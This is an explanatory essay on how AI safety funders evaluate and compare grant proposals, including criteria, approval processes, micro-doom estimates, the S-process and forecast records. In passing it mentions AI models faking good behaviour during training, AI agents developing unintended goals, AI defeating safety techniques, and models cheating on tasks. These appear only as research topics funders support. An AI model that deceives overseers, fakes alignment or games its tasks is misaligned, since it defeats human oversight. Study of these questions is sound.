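| Scale | Does the request fit the usual first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years? | What it could achieve before a renewal, since its campaign may take three years |

The expression of interest mainly tested the first three criteria, and two of those concern the applicant more than the project. Even the theory of change is partly evidence about the applicant, because it shows how they think. If the institute wrote a page on how to win over Congress and one sentence on why reports would avert a catastrophe, an investigator would learn something about its judgment as well as its plan.

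The cost-effectiveness criterion is weaker than its name suggests, because it covers whether the budget suits the work, and a project can have a suitable budget and still achieve nothing. The criteria also do not cover what would happen without the grant, though Coefficient Giving said the list was not exhaustive.

For research proposals, Coefficient Giving suggested asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy, a test any donor could use. A study of whether reporting systems have prevented accidents in other industries would pass. If they have, the institute has better evidence for the weakest step in its theory of change, and if they haven't, it should probably do something else.

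Established organisations could ask Coefficient Giving for general support, which they could spend as they liked. Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for these grants and expected an organisation's plans to resemble its past successful work.

### When the call supplies the theory

The governance call left applicants to explain how their work would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The same funder, Open Philanthropy, did much of that explaining itself in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months and named 21 research areas. It starred eight favourites, such as experiments on whether AI models fake good behaviour during training, and said it would set a high bar for another three.

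Open Philanthropy also described the two scenarios behind its choices. In one, AI agents of roughly human ability develop goals that nobody gave them. In the other, AI systems far more capable than people defeat the safety techniques that worked on their predecessors. Applicants first sent 300 words, and the funder warned them that it might ask how their proposal connected to these scenarios. For a small grant, further details and a short video call would probably be enough.

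A researcher who proposed an experiment on faked behaviour therefore mainly had to show that the experiment would produce an answer and that they could carry it out. They didn't need to argue that faking matters. This arrangement lets a good experimentalist with no particular views about catastrophe do useful work. But if the funder is wrong about which problems matter, the mistake affects every project in that area.

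Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research. Two of the three areas with a high bar were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to controlling superintelligence. The funder thought new approaches might be necessary because every existing one could fail. The high bar was probably sensible for proposals that its staff would struggle to judge, but it fits Braun's complaint that ambitious researchers face worse odds.

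Other funders have written calls in the same way. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million for work on countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. The foundation wants these countries to recognise what is at stake in AI, build leverage through assets such as the chip supply chain, and use that leverage to make AI safer. Applicants could choose one of these steps and propose work to strengthen it.

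### Longview's questions and its case against the grant

Longview Philanthropy starts with a longlist from its own researchers and outside experts, then investigates the most promising projects in two stages. It first asks what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case depends on, and what would happen if Longview did not recommend it. It also considers the competence of the key people, the grantee's strengths and weaknesses, the track record of this kind of work, and how to think about cost-effectiveness. It asks why the grant might fail and what harm it could do.

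Funders usually ask about the applicant's record, but it is useful to ask about this kind of work too. The institute might have an excellent history of getting rules adopted. But reporting systems in hospitals have often made little difference, and a funder who looked only at the institute's staff would miss this.

In the second stage, the investigator resolves any remaining questions, settles the budget and makes concrete predictions about the grant's effects. Longview recommends the grant only if at least two staff members consider it exceptional. Donors then receive a written report with the best case against the grant, Longview's reasons for recommending it anyway, and predictions with probabilities.

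For the institute, the case against the grant might be that Congress will act only after a disaster, if at all, whoever drafts the rule. One prediction might be a 40 per cent chance that a member of Congress introduces the rule, with its near-miss clause, by the end of 2027. At later check-ins, Longview asks how the grant performed relative to expectations and whether it would make the grant again. A written prediction makes it harder to judge the grant too generously, although it can cover only the early steps in the theory of change.

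The written case against a grant is most useful when it comes from someone who would be content to see the grant refused. An investigator who has spent weeks on a promising project will find it hard to argue against, and a colleague who came to the project late may write a better case.

### Vague cases and harmful ones

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which members of the Long-Term Future Fund's team started in 2023, is more relaxed about the theory of change. According to *Our grantmaking process*, it prefers applicants with a concrete idea of how their work could reduce risk, but will support a sufficiently promising project whose case is vaguer or less direct. It also favours applicants with a track record, but accepts people with no experience in AI safety if other signs suggest they could do well.

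The fund also considers what funders could learn from a grant. It gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. The team first funded him while working for the Long-Term Future Fund, when other funders doubted the value of explaining technical ideas outside papers and dense blog posts. The team wanted both to support the videos and to find out whether this kind of communication could work. Miles has since reached hundreds of thousands of new people, and the team considers the grant one of its better ones.

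The size of an audience doesn't show that the risk of catastrophe fell, and the team is judging its own decision. Still, the example suggests that a project with a vague case for impact can deserve money if the funder can say in advance what it would learn. A funder could do that for a few videos, even though nobody could have said what viewers would go on to do. A project that is also vague about what anyone would learn from it has much less to offer.

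The fund is stricter about harm. An investor in a failed start-up loses at most the investment, but a bad grant can leave the world worse off. Fund managers therefore try to screen out projects that are too likely to do serious damage. They worry most about work that speeds up AI progress and about "safety-washing", which gives dangerous AI an undeserved reputation for safety. For example, an applicant who proposes to measure AI agents' general abilities would have to answer the objection that investors use such measurements to decide what to build.

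Coefficient Giving's criterion tests whether applicants can see the risks in their own work. This is a good way to test their judgment, but it is a poor safeguard because the applicants most likely to do harm may be unable to see those risks. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one manager writes up each application's benefits and drawbacks, and the other managers can read this assessment before scoring the application.

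### Faster decisions

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator often writes a short case for senior staff before starting a full investigation. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then sends a longer case to their manager and senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two. An outside partner still has to complete legal checks, but more than 99.5 per cent of the grants that reach this point are funded.

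In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and cut some steps, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days, which would probably have taken five to 15 weeks at the older pace.

The funder wants to move quickly because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and because it wants organisations to have time to hire and plan before more donors arrive. Slow decisions also harm applicants. A former grantmaker there recalled proposals that seemed good enough but sat in a queue, or were rejected, because nobody had time to evaluate them.

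Losing a second or third approver matters little for an organisation with years of results, but it matters more for a new one, and some new organisations now receive very large sums. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is 80 times the governance call's usual one-year maximum for a first-time grantee. Alignment research can cost far more than policy work, and the largest grants may still need more than two approvers. But the earlier practice of starting small and renewing after some evidence of success protected the funder from its own mistakes in a way that a second approver can't.

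Each investigator is also responsible for a lot of grant money. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving wrote that his team would make over $140 million in technical safety grants that year with three grant investigators, or about $47 million each. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's AI governance team, told applicants for similar jobs that they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. He added that general grantmaking roles often suit people straight out of university.

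Because of this staff shortage, outsiders shouldn't read much into the absence of a grant. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, someone who has served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million, and asked why the money wasn't reaching them. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might be looking for other funders to reduce its dependence on one, or its extra work might fall below the current bar. It might also be waiting in the queue, or have grown since its last grant, and his staff couldn't re-examine every grantee every few months.

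### When the funder has the idea

Coefficient Giving closed the governance call so that its staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps in the field, which it calls active grantmaking. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (Muehlhauser, 2025) describes three steps: design a project that would fill an important gap, find a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. The founder's strengths and views then reshape the project.

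Coefficient Giving made the search public in September 2026 with Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety initiatives. *About Project Tailwind* says the funder is also using talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and approaching people directly. Early grants of $200,000 to $2 million usually pay someone to develop an idea, build a team and test the approach over nine to 18 months. The largest grants can exceed $200 million. The governance call, by contrast, had discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims.

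Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* about Tailwind say founders will need "a compelling theory of change" and invite them to propose ideas that aren't on the funder's list. Promising candidates describe their track record, abilities and vision, then attend a short pitch meeting, and the funder aims to decide quickly afterward. A founder may finish the theory of change after receiving an early grant, so the first decision has to depend mostly on the person.

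Grantmakers also encourage applicants to expand their ideas. Mendel says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals rather than choosing among those he has. In about 2024, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and, after several conversations, gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to start something ambitious in software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They founded Theorem, which Mendel says was the first start-up of its kind to enter the Y Combinator accelerator and raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group.

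The founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant, which is good evidence that Mendel changed what they did. But this doesn't establish that he reduced the risk from AI. He hoped verified software would strengthen defences against AI and make it harder for models to cheat on their tasks, and a high valuation doesn't show that either has happened. The Tailwind FAQ warns founders that a company's revenue won't necessarily track the impact they care about.

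### Who tests the funder's theory?

A grantmaker may well write a better theory of change than an applicant. Grantmakers see many proposals and often have private information about why earlier projects disappointed. They also know what other groups are doing, and an applicant may be proposing something that two of those groups have already started.

The grantmaker, who would normally look for flaws in the plan, has now helped to write it. Suppose a grantmaker designs the institute and recruits a former official to run it, because a better system for tracking and reporting AI incidents is on Muehlhauser's list of gaps. The grantmaker already believes that incident reports prevent catastrophes, which was the most doubtful step in the institute's case. The official either believes it too or has been given a generous budget and so has a reason not to object. The proposal may be excellent, but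 it no longer shows how the official thinks, because much of the thinking is the grantmaker's.

The counterfactual question also changes if the funder invented the project and found its founder. The project probably wouldn't have existed without the funder, which makes this part of the case unusually strong. But the founder would have been doing something else. Coefficient Giving thinks that many employees of leading AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects. If one of them leaves a safety team to do so, whatever they would have achieved there reduces the grant's net impact.

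Coefficient Giving vets some of its own ideas. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship with Mendel's team that includes writing up the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects and interviewing outside experts about them. These interviews could catch a bad idea before anyone quits a job to pursue it. The funder's conflict-of-interest rules are less help here. Investigators often have close ties to the people they fund, so the rules require them to disclose close relationships and financial interests, but this doesn't cover an investigator's attachment to their own idea.

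After three calls with Coefficient Giving, one commenter on Mendel's post concluded that the funder could support work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed technical picture of those problems. The commenter proposed giving money to experienced researchers, who would grant it to others while keeping their jobs. Another Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that without Mendel, its grants in interpretability and theory would have been fewer and less effective. If one hire can make that much difference, the gaps a funder sees must depend a good deal on whom it has hired.

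The simplest remedy is to have a second person approve the grant who had no part in designing it. That person should also see which parts of the theory of change came from the founder. For the institute, the official could write a page, before reading the grantmaker's answer, on why incident reports might prevent nothing. An official who finds the weakness without help and has an idea for testing it has shown some of the judgment the funder is paying for.

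It also helps to check which of a proposal's claims a person's reputation supports. Tsimerman's Fields Medal is good evidence that leading mathematicians will listen to him, but much weaker evidence that their work will make AI safer, so an approver needs some other reason to believe the second claim.

A small planning grant is another way to test a proposal, because the founder may find that the project shouldn't go ahead. The Tailwind FAQ recommends talking first to people who may already be working on the problem, and accepts that some founders will decide to start a team at an existing organisation instead. If nearly every planning grant leads to a request for a larger one, either the funder is extremely good at choosing ideas or its founders have learned to say what will get them funded.

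## How are unlike projects compared with one another?

A proposal can pass every test in an investigation and still lose to one that has almost nothing in common with it, because there isn't enough money for both. The invented policy institute might compete, for example, with the training programme imagined earlier, which needed $500,000 and would add three researchers to the field. To choose between them, a funder needs a common unit or some way of deciding without one.

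### Micro-dooms

A micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe, so the institute's estimate of 0.000075 comes to 75 micro-dooms. To compare the institute with other projects, a funder divides this by the cost. The result is 37.5 micro-dooms per million dollars if the campaign needs only one year's budget of $2 million, or 12.5 if it takes three years and $6 million.

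To assess the training programme, the funder needs to know what one more researcher achieves. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers three models for estimating this, which its author calls "extremely naive and simple".

The simplest model assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, with every newcomer contributing equally. Ten points is 100,000 micro-dooms, so each of the 9,650 newcomers averts about 10. Another model assumes diminishing returns, with each doubling of the workforce adding the same benefit. If the workforce is 350 now and would lower the risk by a total of 20 points at an ideal size of 100,000, the next person averts 49 micro-dooms. The last model divides a 10-point reduction among the existing 350 people and assumes that a tenth of them account for nine-tenths of it. The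 average person averts 286 micro-dooms, but the median person averts only 31.

If each new researcher averts between 10 and 49 micro-dooms, the training programme averts 60 to 294 per million dollars. That is roughly five to 24 times the institute's rate of 12.5, but the two rates cannot be compared directly because they start from different risks. The institute put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, while the post assumes that it is above 20 per cent, and a risk of 1 per cent cannot fall by 10 percentage points. If the funder scales the programme's figures down twentyfold to match, the programme averts 3 to 15 micro-dooms per million dollars, a range that includes the institute's rate. A funder has to check that both estimates start from the same risk before comparing any two projects in micro-dooms.

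One commenter on the post pointed out that people can also disagree about how long the danger will last. A project that gets the world safely through the next ten years removes nearly all the risk if the danger lasts only that long, but leaves most of it if the danger lasts a thousand years. Two people could therefore agree about what a project does this decade and still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of how many micro-dooms it averts.

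Comparing projects by micro-dooms averted avoids disputes about how many people the future could contain. People who think it could contain 10^20 and people who think 10^40 cannot reconcile their estimates of a project's total value, but they can still agree that one project averts twice as many micro-dooms as another.

### What the career models depend on

The results depend mostly on an assumption about how much AI safety researchers have already reduced the risk. The average of 286 micro-dooms is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. The model with diminishing returns has no explicit figure for what the first 350 people have achieved, but its formula implies almost the same reduction, about 10 points. Nobody has evidence that the reduction has been that large. If it has been a tenth of a point, the average falls from 286 to about 3.

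The size of the current workforce also has a large effect. With 3,500 people instead of 350, the next person to join averts about 5 micro-dooms instead of 49. This matters in practice because the field is growing. The ideal workforce size seems the most speculative input, but it has much less effect. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the result only from 49 to about 35.

The author concludes that one more career averts at least one micro-doom and that this is worth about $40 million. Averting a micro-doom is equivalent to saving 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, and GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, the institute's 75 micro-dooms are worth $3 billion. Even its lowest estimate, 1.1 micro-dooms, is worth $44 million, about seven times what the campaign costs. Almost any safety project with a plausible account of its impact would pass this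 test, so the test can't help a funder choose between them.

A commenter answered with an argument that Holden Karnofsky made in 2011, when he was still at GiveWell. If the inputs to an estimate are guesses, a funder should combine the result with what it already believed about projects of that kind, and give a rough estimate less weight than a careful one.

Suppose a funder believes that a typical project averts 1 micro-doom per million dollars. The institute claims 12.5, and the estimate for a rival project is 60. The usual formula for combining an estimate with the funder's prior belief averages the logarithms of the two figures, weighting each by the inverse square of its uncertainty. The funder thinks the institute's estimate is about as uncertain as its own belief, so the two get equal weight and the best guess for the institute is 3.5. The rival's estimate is twice as uncertain, so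 it gets a quarter of the weight of the prior belief and the best guess for the rival is 2.3. The institute is therefore the better choice, although the rival's original estimate was nearly five times higher.

The funder's starting figure is also a guess, since nobody has measured a micro-doom. Karnofsky thought that people could rarely make this adjustment with a formal calculation, and said that GiveWell's recommendations involved "a strong dose of intuition". An AI safety funder probably needs to rely on judgement even more, because it has nothing like malaria cases to count.

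Another commenter, who also preferred judgement, argued that most research has little value, that much of it would have appeared later anyway, and that its usefulness often fades quickly. On this view, a figure for the average career does little to help a funder choose between two researchers, especially if a tenth of researchers do nearly all the good.

### Scores and thresholds

At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, each manager who assesses an application scores it from −5 to +5 based on their overall judgement, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. The Long-Term Future Fund also rates applications numerically and compares them with a bar.

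Suppose three managers give the institute 4, 3 and 1. The average is 2.67, which passes at a threshold of 2.5 and fails at 3. The training programme gets three 3s and passes either way. A group that plans to demonstrate dangerous AI abilities in public gets 5, 5 and −2, so its average is also 2.67. The average doesn't show that two managers think this group is outstanding and one thinks it would do harm, while nobody feels strongly about the institute. A funder looking for rare successes should be interested in the two 5s, and a funder worried about harm should find out why the third manager gave it −2.

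Averaging also assumes that the managers use the scale in the same way. If one manager's 4 means the same as another's 2, an applicant's chances depend on who reads the application. A score also doesn't show how the manager accounted for cost. A 4 for a $50,000 project and a 4 for a $2 million project are comparable only if each manager has already considered what else the money could fund. The other managers may also read the investigator's assessment before they score, so the three scores can't be treated as independent opinions. The fund could easily ask them to write down a first score before reading the assessment.

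The scale goes below zero, unlike the institute's chain of probabilities, so a manager who thinks a project would do harm can give it a negative score.

A fund's bar for grants depends on how much money it has as well as on how good the applications are. In *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, Bergal (2023) says the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects like those it supported. The new bar would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund then put roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants above its bar on hold because it wasn't sure how much money it would have.

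This could happen again on a larger scale. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. Much of the money for AI safety depends on those valuations, so a project that easily clears the bar today could miss it after a crash, even if the project itself is no worse.

### The S-process

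In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, each evaluator, or "recommender", says how much the next dollar would be worth at each organisation, depending on how much the organisation has already received. Recommenders don't have to agree on a unit or even use the same scale. Software then simulates them spending the money.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $200,000 each. The table shows how much they value each further $100,000 for the institute and the training programme.

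| | Institute, first $100,000 | Institute, second | Programme, first $100,000 | Programme, second | Programme, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

1. Ana and Ben take turns giving a small amount, say $1,000, to whatever they value most at that point. Both start with the institute, and they continue until it has $100,000, half from each of them.
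2. The institute's next dollar is now worth less to both of them than the programme's first. They switch to the programme and continue until it has $200,000. Each of them has $50,000 left.
3. Ana values more money for the institute at 4 and more for the programme at 2, so she gives the rest to the institute. Ben values them at 3 and 4, so he gives the rest to the programme.

The institute ends up with $150,000 and the programme with $250,000.

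If Ana multiplied all her numbers by 100, the result would be the same, because the process compares her numbers only with each other. Scoring generously therefore doesn't give a recommender more influence, though it would if the fund averaged scores. A recommender's influence depends on how much money the funder lets them direct. If the funder gave Ana $300,000 and Ben $100,000, and they split shared costs in that proportion, the institute would get $175,000 and the programme $225,000. Only $25,000 would move, because Ana and Ben agree about the first $300,000.

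According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommenders vote on which topics to discuss, talk through their evaluations, and keep updating the simulation until the end of the last meeting. Recommenders specify how much they value each additional dollar to an organisation, and funders do the same for each additional dollar that a recommender directs. In at least one round, funders could also adjust the final amounts.

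The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that twelve recommenders took part that year, divided among a main track and two others called Fairness and Freedom. Tallinn was the funder. By 2026 Dustin Moskovitz was contributing too, and the two funders' shares of a grant could differ widely. The fund's list of grants shows $37,000 from Tallinn and $166,000 from Moskovitz for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network.

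The process is demanding for recommenders. Ana has to know what the institute would do with a second $100,000, which applicants rarely explain well. She also has to be honest, because if she expects Ben to fund the institute anyway, she could pretend not to value it and save her money for a favourite of her own. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times, thinks people can game the system a little, but not without being obvious.

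*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a more immediate problem, which is that recommenders have too little time to assess applications. The fund's 2026 round had over 200 applications, even after it filtered out those without an initial endorsement. Recommenders are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, which allows about nine minutes per application and leaves no time for meetings. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down", though his overall view of it remained positive.

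### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the software behind the S-process, launched a version for other funders in July 2026. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that funders and evaluators each submit a "funding order", the order in which they would spend money if acting alone. When several want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the rest.

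Habryka's main change addresses the problem Mowshowitz describes. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, attend meetings or use a rubric, and he encourages them to stick to subjects they know. This should improve individual judgements, but it may weaken the comparison between unlike projects. If Ana evaluates only policy and Ben only training, neither has compared the institute with the programme, so the funder makes that comparison when deciding how much to trust Ana and Ben.

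Choosing between evaluators takes a donor much less time than choosing between projects. Habryka recommends spending about 10 hours for a funder who doesn't know any of the evaluators and about 50 for one who wants to pick projects directly. A funder who already trusts an evaluator could finish in two or three hours.

Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3 per cent. An evaluator who attracts $2 million earns $40,000, whether or not the projects succeed. Paying evaluators is reasonable, since a first round takes at least 40 or 50 hours, but the fee rewards them for persuading funders. Funders can compare the evaluators' written reasoning and watch recordings of their debates, which should make it harder to persuade them without good arguments.

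No funder or evaluator can veto another's grant. One manager scored the public demonstration at −2, but two enthusiasts could still fund it, and the sceptic could only argue against it. This would help both unusual projects and harmful ones. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which tries to screen out harmful projects, planned to contribute about $2 million to the first round but would control only its own share.

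Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the largest funders. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and plans a new round every three months. For projects that can't wait, a funder can give someone a budget to make grants immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also decides to fund it, the $10,000 goes back into the person's budget. The budget therefore runs out unless later rounds fund the projects that person chose.

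### Comparisons for outside donors

Lightcone Commons is meant for people who give away at least $100,000 a year. Smaller donors can choose a fund or look for a public comparison of individual organisations. Giving What We Can compares some of the funds.

A few people have reviewed organisations in their own time. Larks, a pseudonymous donor, published annual reviews that covered organisations one by one. Nuño Sempere wrote "shallow evaluations" of organisations working to improve the long-term future. Mowshowitz published long guides to nonprofits in 2024 and 2025 and planned another for 2026. He began them after serving as a recommender, and they draw on judgements he formed while reading applications that his readers can't see. He usually leaves out subjects he doesn't follow closely, so the guides' coverage reflects his interests.

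In 2025 a writer working with Manifund asked whether it could do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. The writer planned to estimate how cost-effective further donations to each organisation would be. With more than 50 organisations to cover in about 20 hours, the writer began by sorting them by theory of change.

One writer found it more helpful to divide projects into "guarding" and "robustness" than into technical and governance work, the usual division. Guarding means developing checks so that companies build or release AI models only when it is safe. It includes both technical tests and campaigns for legal standards. Robustness means making the models safer, so that they can pass such checks or operate safely without them. The writer put work that helps others in a separate group and distinguished methods for current models from methods for superintelligent ones.

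This produced a list of 13 nonprofits working on the safety of superintelligent systems, six of which were asking for donations. The writer was "pretty unsure" how to rank the six and didn't try.

Sorting organisations by theory of change shows which ones face the same difficulty. Several of the six would need an AI developer to adopt their methods, so a donor could compare them by asking which developers have tried each method, what happened, and who would have to approve its use. This is much easier than estimating how much each of the six reduces the chance of catastrophe. A donor choosing between guarding and robustness would still have to judge whether governments are likely to enforce checks and whether anyone can build a model that deserves to pass them.

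### Why is this project still looking for money?

A donor who finds a promising project on a public website has reason to be suspicious. Several well-staffed funders look for such projects, and if this one were good, they might already have funded it. Economists call this adverse selection, where the remaining options are worse than average because better-informed buyers have already taken the good ones.

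Suppose 100 projects apply to a large funder, half of them good. The funder supports 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 10 good projects and 40 bad ones, so a donor who picks at random from the remainder has a one-in-five chance of finding a good one, down from one in two in the original pool.

Now suppose the funder has time to read only half the applications. Of the 50 it reads, it turns down 5 good projects and 20 bad ones. The 50 it never reads contain 25 of each. So 30 of the 75 projects still looking for money, or 40 per cent, are good. If the donor can find out which applications the funder never read, the donor can pick from that group, where the chance of finding a good project is 50 per cent.

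AI safety looks more like the second case. Luke Muehlhauser gave the queue at Coefficient Giving as one reason some good organisations still lack money. At Lightspeed Grants, a round that used software similar to the S-process, one evaluator identified $15 million to $20 million of grants that would have met the usual standard, but the round recommended $9.62 million. Mowshowitz said he would gladly have seen his choices in 2026 receive far more than that year's round had to give.

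Even a rejection may be weak evidence about a project's quality. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs a grants programme, explained in *ACX Grants Results* that he had sometimes rejected a project because he couldn't find anyone qualified to evaluate it, or because another funder suited it better. Some of his reviewers recommended rejecting applicants who otherwise looked excellent. They reasoned that anyone clever enough to attempt the project must know about a more suitable funder, so if they still needed this grant, that funder must have turned them down because something was wrong.

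If every funder reasons this way, a project can collect several refusals without anyone having judged its work. The next donor sees the refusals and concludes that the project is weak. New projects are especially vulnerable because they have no other evidence to offer. Timaeus got its first money through Manifund and a grant from Open Philanthropy several months later, so a donor who had waited for the larger funder's approval would have been too late to help it start.

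Sharing applications could reduce the problem. Lightcone Commons imports recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a public platform where anyone can find and evaluate projects to reduce catastrophic AI risk. According to *USD1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the platform should be most useful for small grants, which get the least attention from existing funders. Evaluators in later rounds of Lightcone Commons will also be able to read earlier comments about an applicant. A funder can then see whether a project went unfunded because nobody read its application or because evaluators found a serious flaw.

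Shared comments could also spread one evaluator's mistake to every funder on the platform, unless the other evaluators judge the application before reading the comments. Donors outside the platform can't see the comments, but they can ask the applicant which funders have considered the project, what those funders decided and whether they gave a reason. An applicant who was refused for a specific reason can explain what has changed since, and one who never got an answer can say so.

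## Do funders' judgements turn out to be right?

A donor can learn something about a project from another funder's refusal to support it only if funders usually judge projects well. The best direct evidence on this comes from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose staff record predictions when they recommend grants.

### Predictions attached to grants

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording predictions in early 2016. Each grant recommendation has an optional section for them. For example, one investigator gave a 70 per cent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 of those as true or false.

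Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. The staff did reasonably well by this standard, except when they felt almost certain. Events they rated above 90 per cent happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such events, compared with at least 40 in every other band. Events they rated below 10 per cent, with an average forecast of 6 per cent, happened 12 per cent of the time. A reader pointed out that the errors at both ends suggest overconfidence.

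Good calibration alone isn't very useful. About half of the predictions came true, so someone who gave each one a 50 per cent chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated without showing which were more likely to come true. The Brier score, which accounts for this, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, although they answered different questions and could revise their answers.

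The score equals 0.25, minus a figure for how well the forecasters separated the events that happened from those that didn't, plus a penalty for poor calibration. The subtracted figure can be as high as 0.25, and the staff's was 0.037. Their calibration penalty must have been about 0.004. So the staff had a fair idea of how uncertain they were, but they were not very good at telling which grantees would hit their targets. Luke Muehlhauser's explanation is that calibration takes only reflection and practice, whereas telling which events will happen takes research, and investigators produced most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

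The true record could be better or worse than these figures suggest. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could choose easy events to predict or read an ambiguous result generously. Staff had not yet scored 487 overdue predictions. The figures also combine all of Open Philanthropy's causes, from vaccines to farm animals, so they may not reflect how accurate its AI safety staff are.

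Most importantly, nearly all the predictions were about milestones. A grantmaker could correctly forecast every hire, paper and bill and still fund work that has no effect on the risk. If a member of Congress introduces the hypothetical policy institute's rule, for example, its funder learns that the first step in the chain has happened, but not whether incident reports avert catastrophes, which is the most doubtful step.

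Some of the predictions were about opinions, such as whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant or whether a trusted expert would think the work very good. Getting these right shows that a grantmaker can anticipate what colleagues will think. Only about 2 per cent of the predictions were about something going wrong, which is too few to tell whether staff can foresee harm. Because staff made predictions for grants they were recommending, the record can't show whether they turned down better ones.

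There seems to be no later study, although Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has since multiplied and its investigations have become shorter. GiveWell (2024) has been more open, posting some forecasts about its research and grants on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and offering $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments. If AI safety funders did the same, donors could see whether a grantmaker who has spent weeks on a grant predicts its results better than a well-informed outsider.

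Ordinary predictions also leave out what would have happened without the grant. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a 2026 post by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes an attempt to include this. The company's AI forecaster examined 18 open AI safety proposals. For each, it estimated the chance that someone outside the project would take a costly public action based on its new work by the end of 2028, given no donation, a partial donation or a full one. For ControlAI, the action was 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States backing its campaign statements, and a full donation of $1 million raised the estimated chance from 39 to 70 per cent. For the research group Timaeus, $589,000 raised the estimated chance that others would use its methods from 46 to only 49 per cent.

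Anyone can score these forecasts after 2028, but each project will have received only one amount of money, so nobody can check what would have happened with a different amount. So even if the forecaster is well calibrated about what happened, it may be wrong about the difference a donation makes.

### An outside evaluation of two funds

In 2023, Giving What We Can evaluated the reasoning of six grantmakers and charity evaluators, including Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, to decide which to recommend to its donors. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each, and that planning and correspondence took up much of that time.

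Townsend (2023) reports in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that the evaluators read almost the full case for several of the fund's grants. For the rest, they read what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some of the considerations. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations. Longview had hidden some key points because they were confidential.

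The evaluators could follow the theories of change clearly, and this made them more confident in the grants. They checked one technical grant in some depth for missing considerations and bad inferences, and found none that mattered. But they had no direct experience of the subject and had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises.

The evaluators also found that some investigations were thinner than others, and at least one included barely any discussion of how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked their accuracy only when it renewed a grant. For one older grant, the evaluators themselves compared Longview's forecasts with public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview expected.

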